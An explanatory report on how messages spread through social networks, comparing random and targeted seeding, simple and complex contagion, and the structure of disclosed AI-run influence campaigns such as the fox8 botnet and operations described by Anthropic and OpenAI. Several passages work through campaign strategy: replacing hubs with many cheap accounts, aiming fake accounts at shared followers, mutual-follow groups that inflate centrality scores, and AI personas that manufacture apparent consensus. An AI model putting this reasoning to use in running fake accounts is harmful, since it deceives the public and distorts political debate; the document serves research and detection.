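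The result is different if the surrounding network has a growth factor above 1. With a κ of 100 and the same p, the small accounts still activate about 500 people directly, but those people now have a combined total of about 49,500 further connections. The message soon reaches the platform's own hubs, which do most of the spreading. Removing the campaign's hub or a few hundred of its small accounts would barely change the outcome. The accounts at the top of the ranking would carry the spread, but most of them would be popular users with no part in the campaign.

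### How many extra seeds replace a good choice?

In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) measured the advantage of well-chosen seeds by how many extra randomly chosen seeds it would take to match them. They showed that, in the independent cascade model, either a few more seeds chosen at random spread a message further than the best possible seeds, or even the best seeds achieve limited spread. The result holds across a broad range of random networks, and simulations on real networks support it.

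In a draft of the same paper, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018) set out the theorems, which compare random seeding with an "omniscient" planner. This planner does better than any real one could, by knowing in advance which attempts to pass on the message will succeed. In a large network with random connections, the result of the comparison depends on whether the mean degree times p exceeds 1. This is equivalent to a growth factor above 1, because κ in a Poisson network is one more than the mean degree.

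Above the line, as the network grows, s + x random seeds eventually do at least as well as s seeds chosen by an omniscient planner. The number of extra seeds, x, must also grow, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. On or below the line, even the omniscient planner reaches a fraction of the network that shrinks toward zero. The theorem applies when seeds are few compared with the population.

The proof again tosses all the coins in advance. The live connections join accounts into groups, and a seed activates everyone in its group. If the growth factor exceeds 1, one giant group contains a fixed share of the network and all the others are tiny. The omniscient planner puts one seed in the giant group and can gain little from the rest. Someone who chooses at random needs only one seed to land in that group. With a growth factor of 1.5, the giant group covers about 58 per cent of the network, so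 five random seeds all miss it only about 1 per cent of the time.

The result can hold even where a few accounts have enormous degree. Random seeding rarely picks these hubs, but it often picks their neighbours, because hubs have so many. Akbarpour and colleagues illustrate this with a star, a network in which one central account connects to every other account, with no other connections. If p, the probability of transmission across each connection, is one half, seeding the centre activates about half the network. One random seed activates the centre only half the time, so it achieves about half as much as seeding the centre. Five random seeds activate the centre with probability 31/32, or about 97 per cent.

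The proof also covers networks with power-law degrees. If the tail is heavy enough, with an exponent of 3 or less, the result holds for any fixed p, however small, because κ grows without limit as the network grows. Extensions of the proof cover networks with clusters of friends and directed networks, where one account may pass messages to another but not receive them back.

The number of extra seeds was small in their simulations as well:

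| Setting | Targeted seeds | Random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network of 1,000, growth factor 1.5 | 5, omniscient | 7 | Within 5% |
| Random network of 1,000, growth factor 2 | 20, omniscient | 23 | Within 5% |
| Facebook network of nearly 4,000, p = 0.05 | 11, by centrality | 10 | Random spreads further |
| Indian villages, microfinance | 5, by centrality | 8 | Within 5% |
| Indian villages, microfinance | 10, by centrality | 11 | Within 5% |
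| Chinese villages, weather insurance | 5, by centrality | 6 | Within 5% |

In the Facebook result, ten random seeds beat eleven chosen for their position because the central accounts overlapped. The same kind of overlap let random seeds win in one of the 2003 experiments.

Habiba and Berger-Wolf found a similar pattern with a different approach in *Working for influence*. They multiplied p by a network's density, the share of possible pairs that are connected, and compared the best seeds they could find with random ones. One of their networks showed which people at MIT came near each other, based on Bluetooth data, and another showed which zebras in Kenya associated with each other. They could make each network gradually denser by adding months or days of observations.

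When the product was below about 0.004, the message didn't spread far, although the highest-degree members were nearly the best available seeds. Above about 0.25, it reached almost everyone it could, whoever started it. The choice of seeds made a marked difference only between those values, and the difference was larger in networks with separate communities.

Those cut-offs can't apply to a large platform, because density depends on the number of members. In a network of 96 people, like the Bluetooth one, mean degree times p is about 0.4 when density times p is 0.004, and about 24 when density times p is 0.25. In a network of a million accounts with a mean degree of 10 and a p of 0.05, mean degree times p is 0.5, but density times p is only about 0.0000005. The general pattern is still plausible for platforms, but the growth factor is a better guide to the cut-off.

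### What cheap accounts allow

These results suggest that an operator whose accounts cost almost nothing has little need for hubs, though this is an inference, because Akbarpour and colleagues modelled villagers and Facebook users, not false accounts. If the growth factor is above 1, a few more ordinary accounts make up for a missing hub. If it is below 1, each seed contributes in proportion to its degree, so replacing an account of degree 1,000 takes a hundred accounts of degree 10. The hub would then be worth buying only if it cost less than those hundred accounts, and software that runs a hundred accounts can often run a thousand for little more money.

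However, the theorem's random seeds are existing members of the network with typical connections, so a generated account with no followers doesn't count as one. Its operator must first build an audience for it or reach people in some other way, such as by replying to popular posts. That may cost far more than opening the account, and it could take long enough for the platform to notice.

Spreading a campaign through many similar accounts also helps an operator in ways the mathematics doesn't cover. Losing any one account does the campaign little harm, and no single account attracts much attention. These benefits matter to someone running false accounts, though not to a marketer.

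### Do influential people start the big cascades?

Akbarpour and colleagues gave random seeding a few extra accounts. Watts and Dodds (2007) instead compared cascades that each began with one person. Their paper, *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, tested the popular idea that a small group of influential people shapes public opinion. They simulated populations of 10,000 and defined influentials as the 10 per cent who directly influenced the most others.

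In the main model, people adopted an idea once a large enough fraction of those who influenced them had adopted it. Large cascades occurred only when the average number of contacts was neither too low nor too high, and within that range almost anyone could start one. When people had three contacts on average, influentials directly influenced about twice as many people as the average person, but their cascades were barely larger.

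One could object that these influentials were not very influential, so Watts and Dodds built more unequal networks with the same average of three contacts, in which the top person influenced 119 others instead of 12. When large cascades were only just possible, influentials in these networks started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times more people than average. But many easily persuaded people now had very few contacts, so they passed the idea on less. As a result, cascades started by influentials in the unequal networks were, on average, less successful than those started by ordinary people in the more equal ones.

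Watts and Dodds also tested an infection model, closer to the independent cascade, in which each contact has its own chance of succeeding. Influentials again started somewhat larger cascades than other people, but this advantage was always smaller than their advantage in number of direct contacts. This was true even in the very unequal networks, because ordinary people started large cascades too. In sparse versions of those networks, the first people to catch the idea were mostly influentials, as expected if messages reach hubs first.

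Their conclusion that easily influenced people drive most large cascades may not hold on social media. They studied personal influence and deliberately left out media figures and bloggers with large followings. They also knew of no study showing that one person had directly influenced more than a hundred others. Many accounts now have millions of followers, though an account doesn't necessarily influence everyone who follows it. Their work supports the claim that a large cascade doesn't need an influential starter, but it doesn't show that accounts with millions of followers are unimportant.

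### Where a hub sits

The formula for κ uses only the degrees, so it treats the network as random in every other respect. Kitsak and colleagues shuffled the connections in real networks while keeping each node's degree the same. In the shuffled networks, all the hubs moved to the core and were about equally good at spreading an infection, so degree and k-shell carried nearly the same information. Position therefore explains why the hubs at the edge of the real networks spread little. Two networks with the same κ can differ in which hubs matter, and a ranking by degree can't show the difference.

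This finding applies when p is fairly low. Kitsak and colleagues chose small values so that outbreaks stayed limited, and noted that at high values an infection covers almost the whole network wherever it starts. The best way they found to choose several seeds was to pick accounts with a high degree or k-shell score, no two of which are directly connected.

They also simulated an infection that people can catch repeatedly, which they compared to rumours that people need reminding of. In the real networks, this infection could survive in the inner shells even when p was too low for it to spread widely. After shuffling, the hospital network no longer had those high shells, and the infection died out. A claim could similarly persist within a tightly connected community long after it has stopped spreading elsewhere, and the growth factor for the whole network would not show it.

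K-shell also has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues tested it on their nine networks by comparing outbreaks started by the highest-scoring members with outbreaks started by the best spreaders. In three networks, including the larger email network, k-shell came within 6 per cent of the best possible result and clearly beat degree. In three others, including the smaller email network and a network of physicists, it fell more than 20 per cent short and did clearly worse than degree. Results in the remaining three were mixed.

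The cause was what Liu and colleagues call core-like groups, whose members mostly connect to each other. In the physicists' network, nearly all the connections of the innermost shell stayed inside it. Connections within such a group keep its members' scores high, but a message that starts there does not easily spread outside it. When Liu and colleagues rewired the networks to break up these groups without changing anyone's degree, k-shell worked well again.

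An operator could create a core-like group by making false accounts follow one another. If a thousand accounts each had fifty mutual connections within the group, all of them would have a k-shell score of at least 50, even if no real person followed them. A high score could therefore help an analyst find a campaign that spreads very little, or lead the analyst to overestimate its influence, though this is again an inference.

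### The case for targeting central people

Trials with real people offer some support for targeting. In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) varied which farmers first learned about a new agricultural technology in a field experiment across 200 villages in Malawi. They found that choosing central farmers was important for starting its spread. They attribute this partly to farmers' need to learn from several people before they adopt, which the independent cascade model doesn't allow for.

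Akbarpour and colleagues accept that network targeting can matter in such cases. Commenting in 2018 on an earlier version of the Malawi study, they noted that the technology had hardly spread beyond the first farmers under any method, and their theorem allows for targeting to do better in that situation. They also objected that field studies usually compare methods using the same number of seeds, because adding only one or two random seeds may match a statistically significant advantage for central ones. Mapping the network is also expensive. One estimate they cite puts surveys in 120 Indian villages at about $190,000 and more than eight months of work.

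Trials elsewhere have had mixed results. *The Influence "Paradox"* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026) lists several in which targeting well-connected people achieved the desired change, including an anti-smoking programme in schools. In others, it did no better than random targeting and sometimes did worse. In one of these trials, which had 5,773 participants in 32 Honduran villages, researchers promoted multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water. In some villages they started with the 5 per cent of people whom others named most often as friends or relatives, and in others with randomly chosen people.

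Hsiao and Christakis reanalysed this trial to see whether unequal connections among villagers explained the results. For chlorine, targeting the best-connected people worked less well in villages where connections were more concentrated on a few people, and its advantage over random targeting was smaller there. For multivitamins, the relationship was flat or slightly positive, mainly because of one village. Only nine villages per product received hub targeting, so other differences between villages could explain part of the pattern. Still, the chlorine result conflicts with the intuition that hubs with more connections are more useful as seeds.

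In the Honduras trial, researchers also asked random people to name a friend and started with that friend. People with many friends are more likely to be named, so this method tends to find well-connected people without a map of the network. It uses the same bias that makes κ larger than the mean degree. Hsiao and Christakis suggest that the method may have worked better than targeting the most popular people because it spread the seeds across each village.

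According to Rossman and Fisher (2021), a highly central person is a better seed than a random one if people can learn only through the network, a common assumption that they consider implausible. Social media users may also encounter a claim through news sites, search engines or a platform's recommendations, so a central seed's advantage may be much smaller in practice than in theory.

Speed is a better reason to start with hubs. Random seeds may need several steps to reach a well-connected account, and a campaign that starts with one skips those steps. In the star network, the centre activates half the network in the first step, while any other seed activates at most one account. In simulations on the Indian villages, Akbarpour and colleagues found that random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match central seeding when the message had one or two steps to spread, but fewer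 than 7 when it had four. An operator trying to spread a false story on the eve of an election might therefore pay for a famous account, even if a thousand small ones would reach as many people by the following week.

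## What changes if people respond only to several accounts at once?

In the independent cascade model, one active neighbour can be enough to activate an account. But the farmers in Malawi may have needed to hear from several people, and social media users may be just as cautious about a rumour or a political view. If so, a hub with millions of followers may persuade none of them by itself.

### Simple and complex contagion

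*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) defines a complex contagion as something people adopt only after contact with two or more active sources. One source is enough for a simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score. The paper gives four reasons why people might wait for more than one source. Joining a strike becomes more worthwhile as others join. A surprising story is easier to believe from several people, since one person could have invented it. A cause looks more legitimate once friends support it, and emotions build up in a crowd.

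The definition of complex contagion depends on the number of sources, not the number of exposures. If each exposure has a 5 per cent chance of persuading someone, twenty posts from one account have about a 64 per cent chance of doing so. In a complex contagion, those twenty posts would never persuade anyone, because they all come from the same source.

A person's threshold is the number of active sources they need before they respond. If the threshold is instead a share of their connections, hubs are hard to win over. With a threshold of 10 per cent, someone with 20 connections needs two active sources, while someone with 5,000 needs 500. Centola and Macy give the example of a well-connected manager who hears about an innovation early but adopts it late because so many colleagues haven't adopted it.

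### One hub and three ordinary accounts

Suppose Dana accepts a claim only after seeing it from three different accounts. A hub that she follows could post it every day without persuading her. She would accept it if she saw three accounts with a hundred followers each post it once, although none of them could have persuaded her alone.

This makes it hard to say how much any one account matters. If exactly three accounts reach Dana, deleting any one of them prevents her from accepting the claim, so each seems responsible for the whole effect. If five reach her, deleting any one changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant. Scores based on deleting one account at a time are misleading in both cases, because the accounts produce the effect together.

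The same arithmetic applies to a larger campaign. The table compares one hub with 10,000 followers to 300 small accounts with 100 followers each, and counts only the people they activate directly.

| Campaign | Each contact succeeds 5% of the time | Each person needs three sources |
|---|---|---|
| One hub | 500 | 0 |
| 300 small accounts, no shared followers | 1,500 | 0 |
| 300 small accounts, followers scattered at random among a million people | about 1,500 | about 4 |
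| 300 small accounts, each follower shared by three of them | about 1,430 | 10,000 |

Shared followers are a slight waste in a simple contagion, where one account can be enough to persuade someone, but in a complex contagion, where people respond only to several accounts, the campaign fails without them. An operator then has to aim many accounts at the same people. Akbarpour and colleagues' finding that a few extra random seeds can replace well-chosen ones doesn't carry over to this case, because scattered seeds rarely reach the same person.

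The hub still helps, because it counts as one source. If it joins in, each of its 10,000 followers needs only two more sources, which 200 small accounts can supply. Without the hub, it would take 300.

### Why the 63 per cent guarantee fails

The greedy method's guarantee requires submodularity, or diminishing returns, which Dana's case violates. The first and second accounts each add only themselves to the spread, but the third adds itself and Dana. If everyone needs three sources, the greedy method also has no basis for choosing its first seed, because any single seed activates only itself.

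The linear threshold model avoids this problem because its thresholds are random. If Dana gives each of the three accounts a weight of one third, each adds a third to her chance of becoming active, so no account adds more than the one before it. Kempe and colleagues pointed out that submodularity holds only on average over the random thresholds and can fail once they are fixed.

They also proved that no fast method can then be expected to guarantee a useful approximation. In a network of n accounts, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the best spread, for any ε above zero. When ε is small, that is only slightly better than the factor of n that any single seed guarantees, since a seed activates at least itself and the best set can't activate more than n accounts.

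The proof extends the Set Cover network, in which each list's account activates the accounts for the items on that list. Kempe and colleagues added a huge number of extra accounts, each of which becomes active only when every item's account is active. If k lists cover all the items, then k seeds activate all the extra accounts. If even one item is left uncovered, the only extra accounts that become active are those chosen as seeds. This gap is so large that even a very rough approximation would be enough to tell whether a cover exists, and so solve Set Cover.

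This is a worst case, built from accounts that respond only after all their neighbours have. Simple methods may still do well on real networks, but without a guarantee like the one for the independent cascade model.

### Wide bridges

Suppose a complex contagion spreads on a ring where everyone is connected to the two nearest people on each side and becomes active only after two of those contacts are active. Two seeds side by side activate the next person, who is connected to both. That person and the nearer seed then activate the one after, and so on until the whole ring is active. Two seeds on opposite sides activate nobody, because no one is connected to both. For a simple contagion on a ring, opposite seeds were the better choice.

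Centola and Macy call the set of connections between two neighbourhoods a bridge, and its width is the number of connections. A single long-distance connection is a narrow bridge. A cold can spread across it, but it gives the person at the far end only one source. Complex contagions spread only when people have several sources, so they need wide bridges. These are common where friends have other friends in common.

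To test this, Centola and Macy simulated 40,000 people on a grid with eight neighbours each and replaced some local connections with random ones. When people needed two sources, cascades reached almost everyone until about 10 per cent of the connections were random, and then suddenly reached less than 1 per cent of people. When people needed three sources, the drop happened when about 3 per cent of the connections were random.

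A repeat of the test used a clustered network with a heavy-tailed degree distribution, where most people had fewer than five connections and a few had more than a hundred. Contagions that needed two sources almost entirely failed once more than 0.1 per cent of the connections were random. Active hubs couldn't persuade poorly connected people who were waiting for someone else to confirm the message. The low degrees contributed to the failure because people with so few connections rarely had a spare path between them.

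### A centrality score for complex contagion

Degree, eigenvector centrality and k-shell all count single connections. Guilbeault and Centola's *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions* (2021) proposes a score based on wide bridges instead. The method starts from an account and its neighbours and traces the chains of bridges wide enough to meet people's thresholds. The account's complex centrality is the average length of these chains to everyone else, with a zero for each person the contagion can't reach. A high score means a contagion starting around the account can travel far.

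They compared this score with five standard ones on 74 friendship networks from American schools, with thresholds from two to six. Each simulation started from the top-ranked student and just enough of that student's friends to meet the threshold. Choosing the first student by complex centrality produced more adopters than choosing by any of the standard scores. With a threshold of one, every method reached everyone. On a scale from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best, complex centrality's advantage over degree was between 0.41 and 0.51, though this scale doesn't show how many extra students adopted. Students with the highest complex centrality often scored low on the standard measures.

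Guilbeault and Centola also used records of how a microfinance programme spread through 43 Indian villages. Once a household with high complex centrality had joined, its contacts were more likely to join than the contacts of households that ranked highest by the standard scores. This is better evidence than a simulation because the adoptions were real. However, the researchers had to estimate the villagers' thresholds and did not assign the starting households at random.

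### Seeding without the best-connected accounts

If hubs can't start a complex contagion alone, it may be possible to start one without them. *A Scalable Heuristic for Viral Marketing Under the Tipping Model* (Shakarian, Eyre and Paulo, 2013) gives a method for finding small sets of seeds that would activate an entire network with fixed thresholds. The method repeatedly removes the account whose remaining connections exceed its threshold by the smallest margin. It stops when no remaining account has enough connections to meet its threshold, and those accounts become the seeds. Each removed account still had enough neighbours when it was removed, so activation can spread from the seeds to all the removed accounts in the reverse order of removal.

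Shakarian and colleagues tested the method on 31 real networks. In 13 networks from social media sites, the seeds averaged less than 2 per cent of the members across thresholds from one to ten. They then deleted the highest-degree members and ran the method again with a threshold of two. In those 13 networks, the seed set was still about 1 per cent of the population after they deleted the top 10 per cent, and in many it stayed that small even after they deleted half. Most of the collaboration and email networks needed about a quarter of their members as seeds.

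These results show that hubs aren't necessary for a complex contagion to spread through many social networks, but spreading one without them may still require many seeds. One of the networks, Friendster, had 5.6 million members, so 1 per cent would be 56,000 seeds. An operator using this method would also have to know the whole network, but would need fewer seeds to persuade only some of its members.

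Shakarian and colleagues compared centrality rankings with their own method on five networks, and the rankings usually did much worse. When everyone needed the same number of sources before responding, the rankings often had to seed most of the network. When the threshold was a share of each person's connections, the results were mixed. On one blogging network, every centrality ranking needed fewer seeds than their method, by about 3 per cent of the population.

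Hubs can also be useful under share-based thresholds. Ou, Buskens and colleagues (2022), in *Influence maximization under limited network information*, simulated a planner who knows the connections of only a few random people and seeds their best-connected neighbours. In heavy-tailed networks, this strategy beat seeding the highest-degree people and seeding a cluster. It also beat seeding random neighbours, even when that approach had 50 per cent more seeds.

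### Manufactured consensus

An operator with many AI-generated accounts can show one person the same claim from several seemingly separate sources. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that swarms of coordinated AI-controlled accounts could create "an illusion of majority agreement". The accounts would plant a claim in different communities and like each other's posts, and people would adjust their opinions to what their peers seemed to think.

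Agreement between three people is evidence for a claim if each has their own reasons for believing it. Three personas run by one model provide no more evidence than one, but a reader who thinks they are unrelated people may count them as three sources.

Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could work from the edge of a social network instead of its centre, because mobilisation often begins at the edge. Share-based thresholds are one reason this might work, since two accounts can make up a tenth of a poorly connected person's contacts. But a claim that people at the edge accept still needs wide bridges to spread further.

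Both ideas are projections. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. Their only citation for the claim about the edge of the network is a 2015 paper by Barberá and colleagues, which predates generated accounts of this kind.

### Do several AI personas persuade more than one?

Experiments with people offer some support for the idea that several speakers are more persuasive than one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had participants discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Every group heard the same arguments, so only the number of speakers differed. The analysis covered 93 people, who rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after the discussions.

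People who disagreed with the agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view after talking to three of them, but 0.16 points away from it after talking to one. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But the number of agents made no difference on one of the two topics, and five agents had no more effect than three. Some people in the five-agent group moved further from the agents' view. *The More, The Stronger*, a similar experiment about two paintings, found that five agents shifted opinions more than one agent did.

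Agreement among the agents also seems to matter. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people faced three agents. They changed their opinions faster and became more confident when all three agents opposed them. A single dissenting agent slowed the change. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants watched an AI agent try to persuade both them and a second agent. They were more receptive after the second agent was persuaded, but while it resisted, they were less receptive than people who faced the persuader alone. Adding a persona can therefore weaken a message if that persona doesn't visibly agree.

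The participants in Song and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to AI, and the conversations lasted about 24 minutes. On social media, people may mistake generated accounts for humans, which could make the accounts more persuasive, but people may also scroll past them in seconds. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), however, reports no reliable advantage from spreading a message over several sources when the simulated readers, which were AI agents, had the same total exposure to it.

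### How good is the evidence for thresholds?

Three accounts can persuade more people than one even if people have no thresholds. In a simple contagion where each account independently succeeds 20 per cent of the time, three accounts together succeed about 49 per cent of the time. If people do have thresholds, the first account should have almost no effect and a later one a much larger effect. An average shift in opinion, as in Song and colleagues' experiment, can't show this pattern.

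Data from social media are even harder to interpret. People tend to befriend those who resemble them, so someone with three friends who share a view may have been likely to adopt it anyway. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) notes that many people adopt after contact with one adopter, even in studies offered as evidence of complex contagion. According to the paper, some of the strongest evidence is indirect and comes from comparing how fast behaviour spreads through clustered and random networks.

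The evidence is even thinner for political opinion. Guilbeault and Centola count political hashtags among complex contagions, citing earlier studies of social media, but people can use a hashtag without changing their minds.

The theory's predictions can also change when there are exceptions to the threshold rule. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) concludes that long-distance connections speed up the spread when people sometimes depart from their thresholds, although Centola and Macy had found the opposite when they tested probabilistic thresholds. Centola and Macy also note that, where everyone has 48 neighbours, it takes surprisingly few people who respond to a single source to make a contagion with a threshold of two spread like a simple one. A campaign on a well-connected platform could therefore spread much as the independent cascade model predicts, even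 if most users wait for a second source.

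## Do AI-generated campaigns really have flat networks?

Several calculations so far have assumed an operator with a thousand similar accounts and no hub. Checking whether real AI-run campaigns look like that requires counting each account's connections. Two researchers did so in 2023 for a botnet (a group of bots under common control). The companies and journalists who exposed the campaigns of 2026 mostly reported how many accounts each campaign had and what they did. Some operators of the 2026 campaigns ran a pool of similar accounts, one built news outlets and used smaller accounts to promote them, and others used the existing audiences of people or organisations.

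### The fox8 botnet

ChatGPT used to refuse forbidden requests with a standard message that included the words "as an AI language model". Operators who posted its output unchecked sometimes posted these refusals too. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for that phrase and found 9,112 accounts that had used it between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked 100 of them by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. But some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer gave the name fox8 to the 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of these sites. These accounts posted stolen selfies and mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

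Yang and Menczer counted each bot's followers and the accounts it followed, and mapped the connections among the bots. The averages and standard deviations they report are enough to calculate the measure of degree inequality from the first section, which equals 1 plus the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean.

| Connections per bot | Mean | Standard deviation | Inequality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
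| Followers on all of Twitter | 74.0 | 36.7 | 1.25 |
| Followers among the other bots | 13.7 | 5.2 | 1.14 |
| Other bots that replied to it | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| Accounts it followed on all of Twitter | 140.4 | 236.6 | 3.84 |

The ratio is 1 when every account has the same degree, and it was 1.46 in the ten-account network around H. Within the botnet, follower counts were more even than in that small example, and only a little less even than in a network with random connections, which would have a ratio of about 1.07. Yang and Menczer concluded that someone had engineered the connections, because follower counts vary far more among ordinary users. The number of accounts each bot followed varied widely, but following many accounts doesn't give a bot an audience.

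Nearly a fifth of the average bot's followers were other fox8 bots. About 0.2 per cent of the possible pairs of bots had a reply between them, compared with 0.016 per cent among the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

This is good evidence that the pool was flat, but it doesn't show that the campaign had no hub. The bots often replied to or reposted accounts outside the group, and one of their most frequent targets was @GlobalEconNews, the official account of one of the three websites. Fox8 bots filled its replies, reposts and likes. Yang and Menczer counted it as an outside account, though the shared website suggests that the same operator may have run it. If the reply network had included one such account, and all 1,036 bots in the main part of the network had replied to it, the inequality ratio would have risen from 1.46 to about 54.

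Fox8 may also be unusual among AI botnets, because Yang and Menczer could only find it through its operator's carelessness. An operator who filtered out the refusals and linked to more than three websites would not have appeared in their search, and may have arranged the accounts differently.

### Pools of similar accounts in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial pool of about 1,000 fake X accounts, similar in size to fox8. A technology company in Istanbul sold access to the platform that ran the accounts, which it aimed mainly at Malaysia. The operators used Claude, Anthropic's model, to build the system and loaded it with census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The software ran each account for a while before using it in a campaign, so that the account would look genuine.

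Customers could also set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. The operators' dashboard showed millions of views for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify that figure. The fake accounts need few followers, because the views go to someone else's posts. Accounts that one program prepares in the same way may well have similar follower counts, but Anthropic reported only the number of accounts, not how many followers each had.

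The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of several campaigns in which AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks without constant instructions, ran fake accounts. US officials told the Times that groups in China and Iran, and two private Israeli firms, had used Chinese open-source models to do this. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and filled them with false information about politics and current events.

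One of the firms, IntelEye, ran about 1,000 fake accounts that discussed the coming Israeli elections, some for and some against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. A co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that this was an influence campaign and described it as research into how people could misuse AI models. Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents used them to comment on posts, without much success. These figures again don't give the accounts' degrees. Bought accounts may come with followers from a previous owner, so they could be less alike than accounts an operator opens on the same day.

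The largest number came from X itself, which announced in August that it had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese bot accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026). Around 200 of them posted about how AI data centres affect electricity prices and the power grid. X didn't disclose the reach of those 200 accounts, how they were connected or what the other accounts were doing. OpenAI found a similar campaign about data centres, also linked to China, and saw no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

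The X case also shows why an analyst can infer little from the size of a pool about how evenly followers are spread within it. Suppose the 200 accounts that posted about data centres had 100 followers each and the rest had none. An analyst who studied only those 200 would find a flat group with an inequality ratio of 1, while one who studied all 200,000 accounts in the same bot farm would get a ratio of 1,000, because 0.1 per cent of the accounts would hold all the followers.

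### Outlets with amplifiers

Another operation in the Anthropic report had two tiers. The operators built about 70 fake news websites and gave each one an X account. More than 250 other X accounts commented on the outlets' posts to make them look popular. Anthropic traced the network to a French advertising agency that seemed to change its political position to suit each client.

The agency registered the websites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and opened most of the commenting accounts that June and July. Claude wrote original articles for the websites and rewrote real journalists' work with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, its websites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic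 of Congo within three minutes of each other.

Anthropic didn't publish each account's number of connections, but the division of labour suggests that the numbers were unequal. If each of 250 commenting accounts had replied to ten outlets, the average outlet would have received replies from about 36 accounts, while a commenting account might have received none. The outlets would then be hubs within the campaign, although 36 connections would not stand out on X as a whole.

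In the first few weeks, the page devoted to Congo became the most shared and most popular account in the operation. A campaign that starts with 70 similar outlets can therefore develop a hub, even if the operator doesn't know in advance which outlet it will be.

However, the Congo page may have owed much of its popularity to other fake accounts. Anthropic reports that most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts at that time had ties to Congo. An account that called itself a Congolese "digital army" also followed several of the outlets. The page was the campaign's leading account, but most of the campaign's content drew little visible response from real people.

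Anthropic placed both this network and the Malaysian platform in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far a campaign spreads from where it began. Anthropic found no evidence in either case that the content had spread into genuine communities.

### Borrowing someone else's audience

An operator can also use a hub it doesn't own. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes one Iranian and one Russian operation that worked partly this way.

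The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They used ChatGPT to edit nearly 100 articles and pitch them to real news outlets, which published them under the false names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). An invented journalist doesn't need followers, since the outlet already has readers. If people repost the article from the outlet's account, the outlet will top a centrality ranking and the journalist may not appear in the network at all.

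The Russian operators set up a research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. They recruited local people to do research for it, apparently without telling them who was in charge, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Much of the centre's published work seems to have been genuine research by these employees. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and they claimed in internal reports that news outlets had picked up some of their false stories. OpenAI's investigators concluded that campaigns aimed at established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

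Other operators have relied on individuals' audiences. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes invented personas, some posing as Chinese immigrants to the United States, that encouraged a real influencer to keep criticising the country. Because the influencer already has an audience, the personas only need to reach one person.

In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had banned Russian accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed at least three experts who are or were at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* (2026) states that none of these experts had heard of the institute. The operators used the experts' reputations, but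 listing their names on a website didn't by itself connect the campaign to their followers.

Anthropic found one operator with direct access to an audience, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who produced daily content for a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and for associated Telegram channels. Anthropic put this operation in Category Four, two levels above the Malaysian platform and the 70 outlets. A station that broadcasts to many listeners is a hub in the ordinary sense, but a network built only from social media accounts would leave out most of its audience.

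### Who measured what

| Case | Figures reported | Likely structure |
|---|---|---|
| fox8 botnet, 2023 | Degrees of 1,140 bots | Flat pool, possibly promoting a hub |
| Malaysian platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Pool that promotes other people's accounts |
| IntelEye | 10,000 accounts bought, about 1,000 working | Pool that comments on other people's posts |
| X's bot farm | About 200,000 accounts, 200 of them posting on data centres | Pool, mostly unexplained |
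| Fake news network | About 70 outlets with X accounts, more than 250 commenting accounts | Outlets and amplifiers, with one leading page |
| Iranian journalists | 7 personas, nearly 100 articles | Borrowed news outlets |
| Russian research centre | One front organisation with local staff | Front organisation and borrowed news outlets |

Operators also combine these methods. The Malaysian platform had its own fake news site, and the Iranian operation both placed articles and left many comments on social media. Asking whether a whole campaign is flat can therefore be misleading, because its commenting accounts may be alike while its articles depend on a few large outlets.

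The table can't show how common each structure is. AI companies notice campaigns that use their models, and they see the operators' requests and the models' replies most clearly. The platforms hold the follower lists and repost data. X has this information for its 200,000 accounts but released only the totals. AI companies may never notice campaigns that run on downloaded models, like those in the New York Times investigation.

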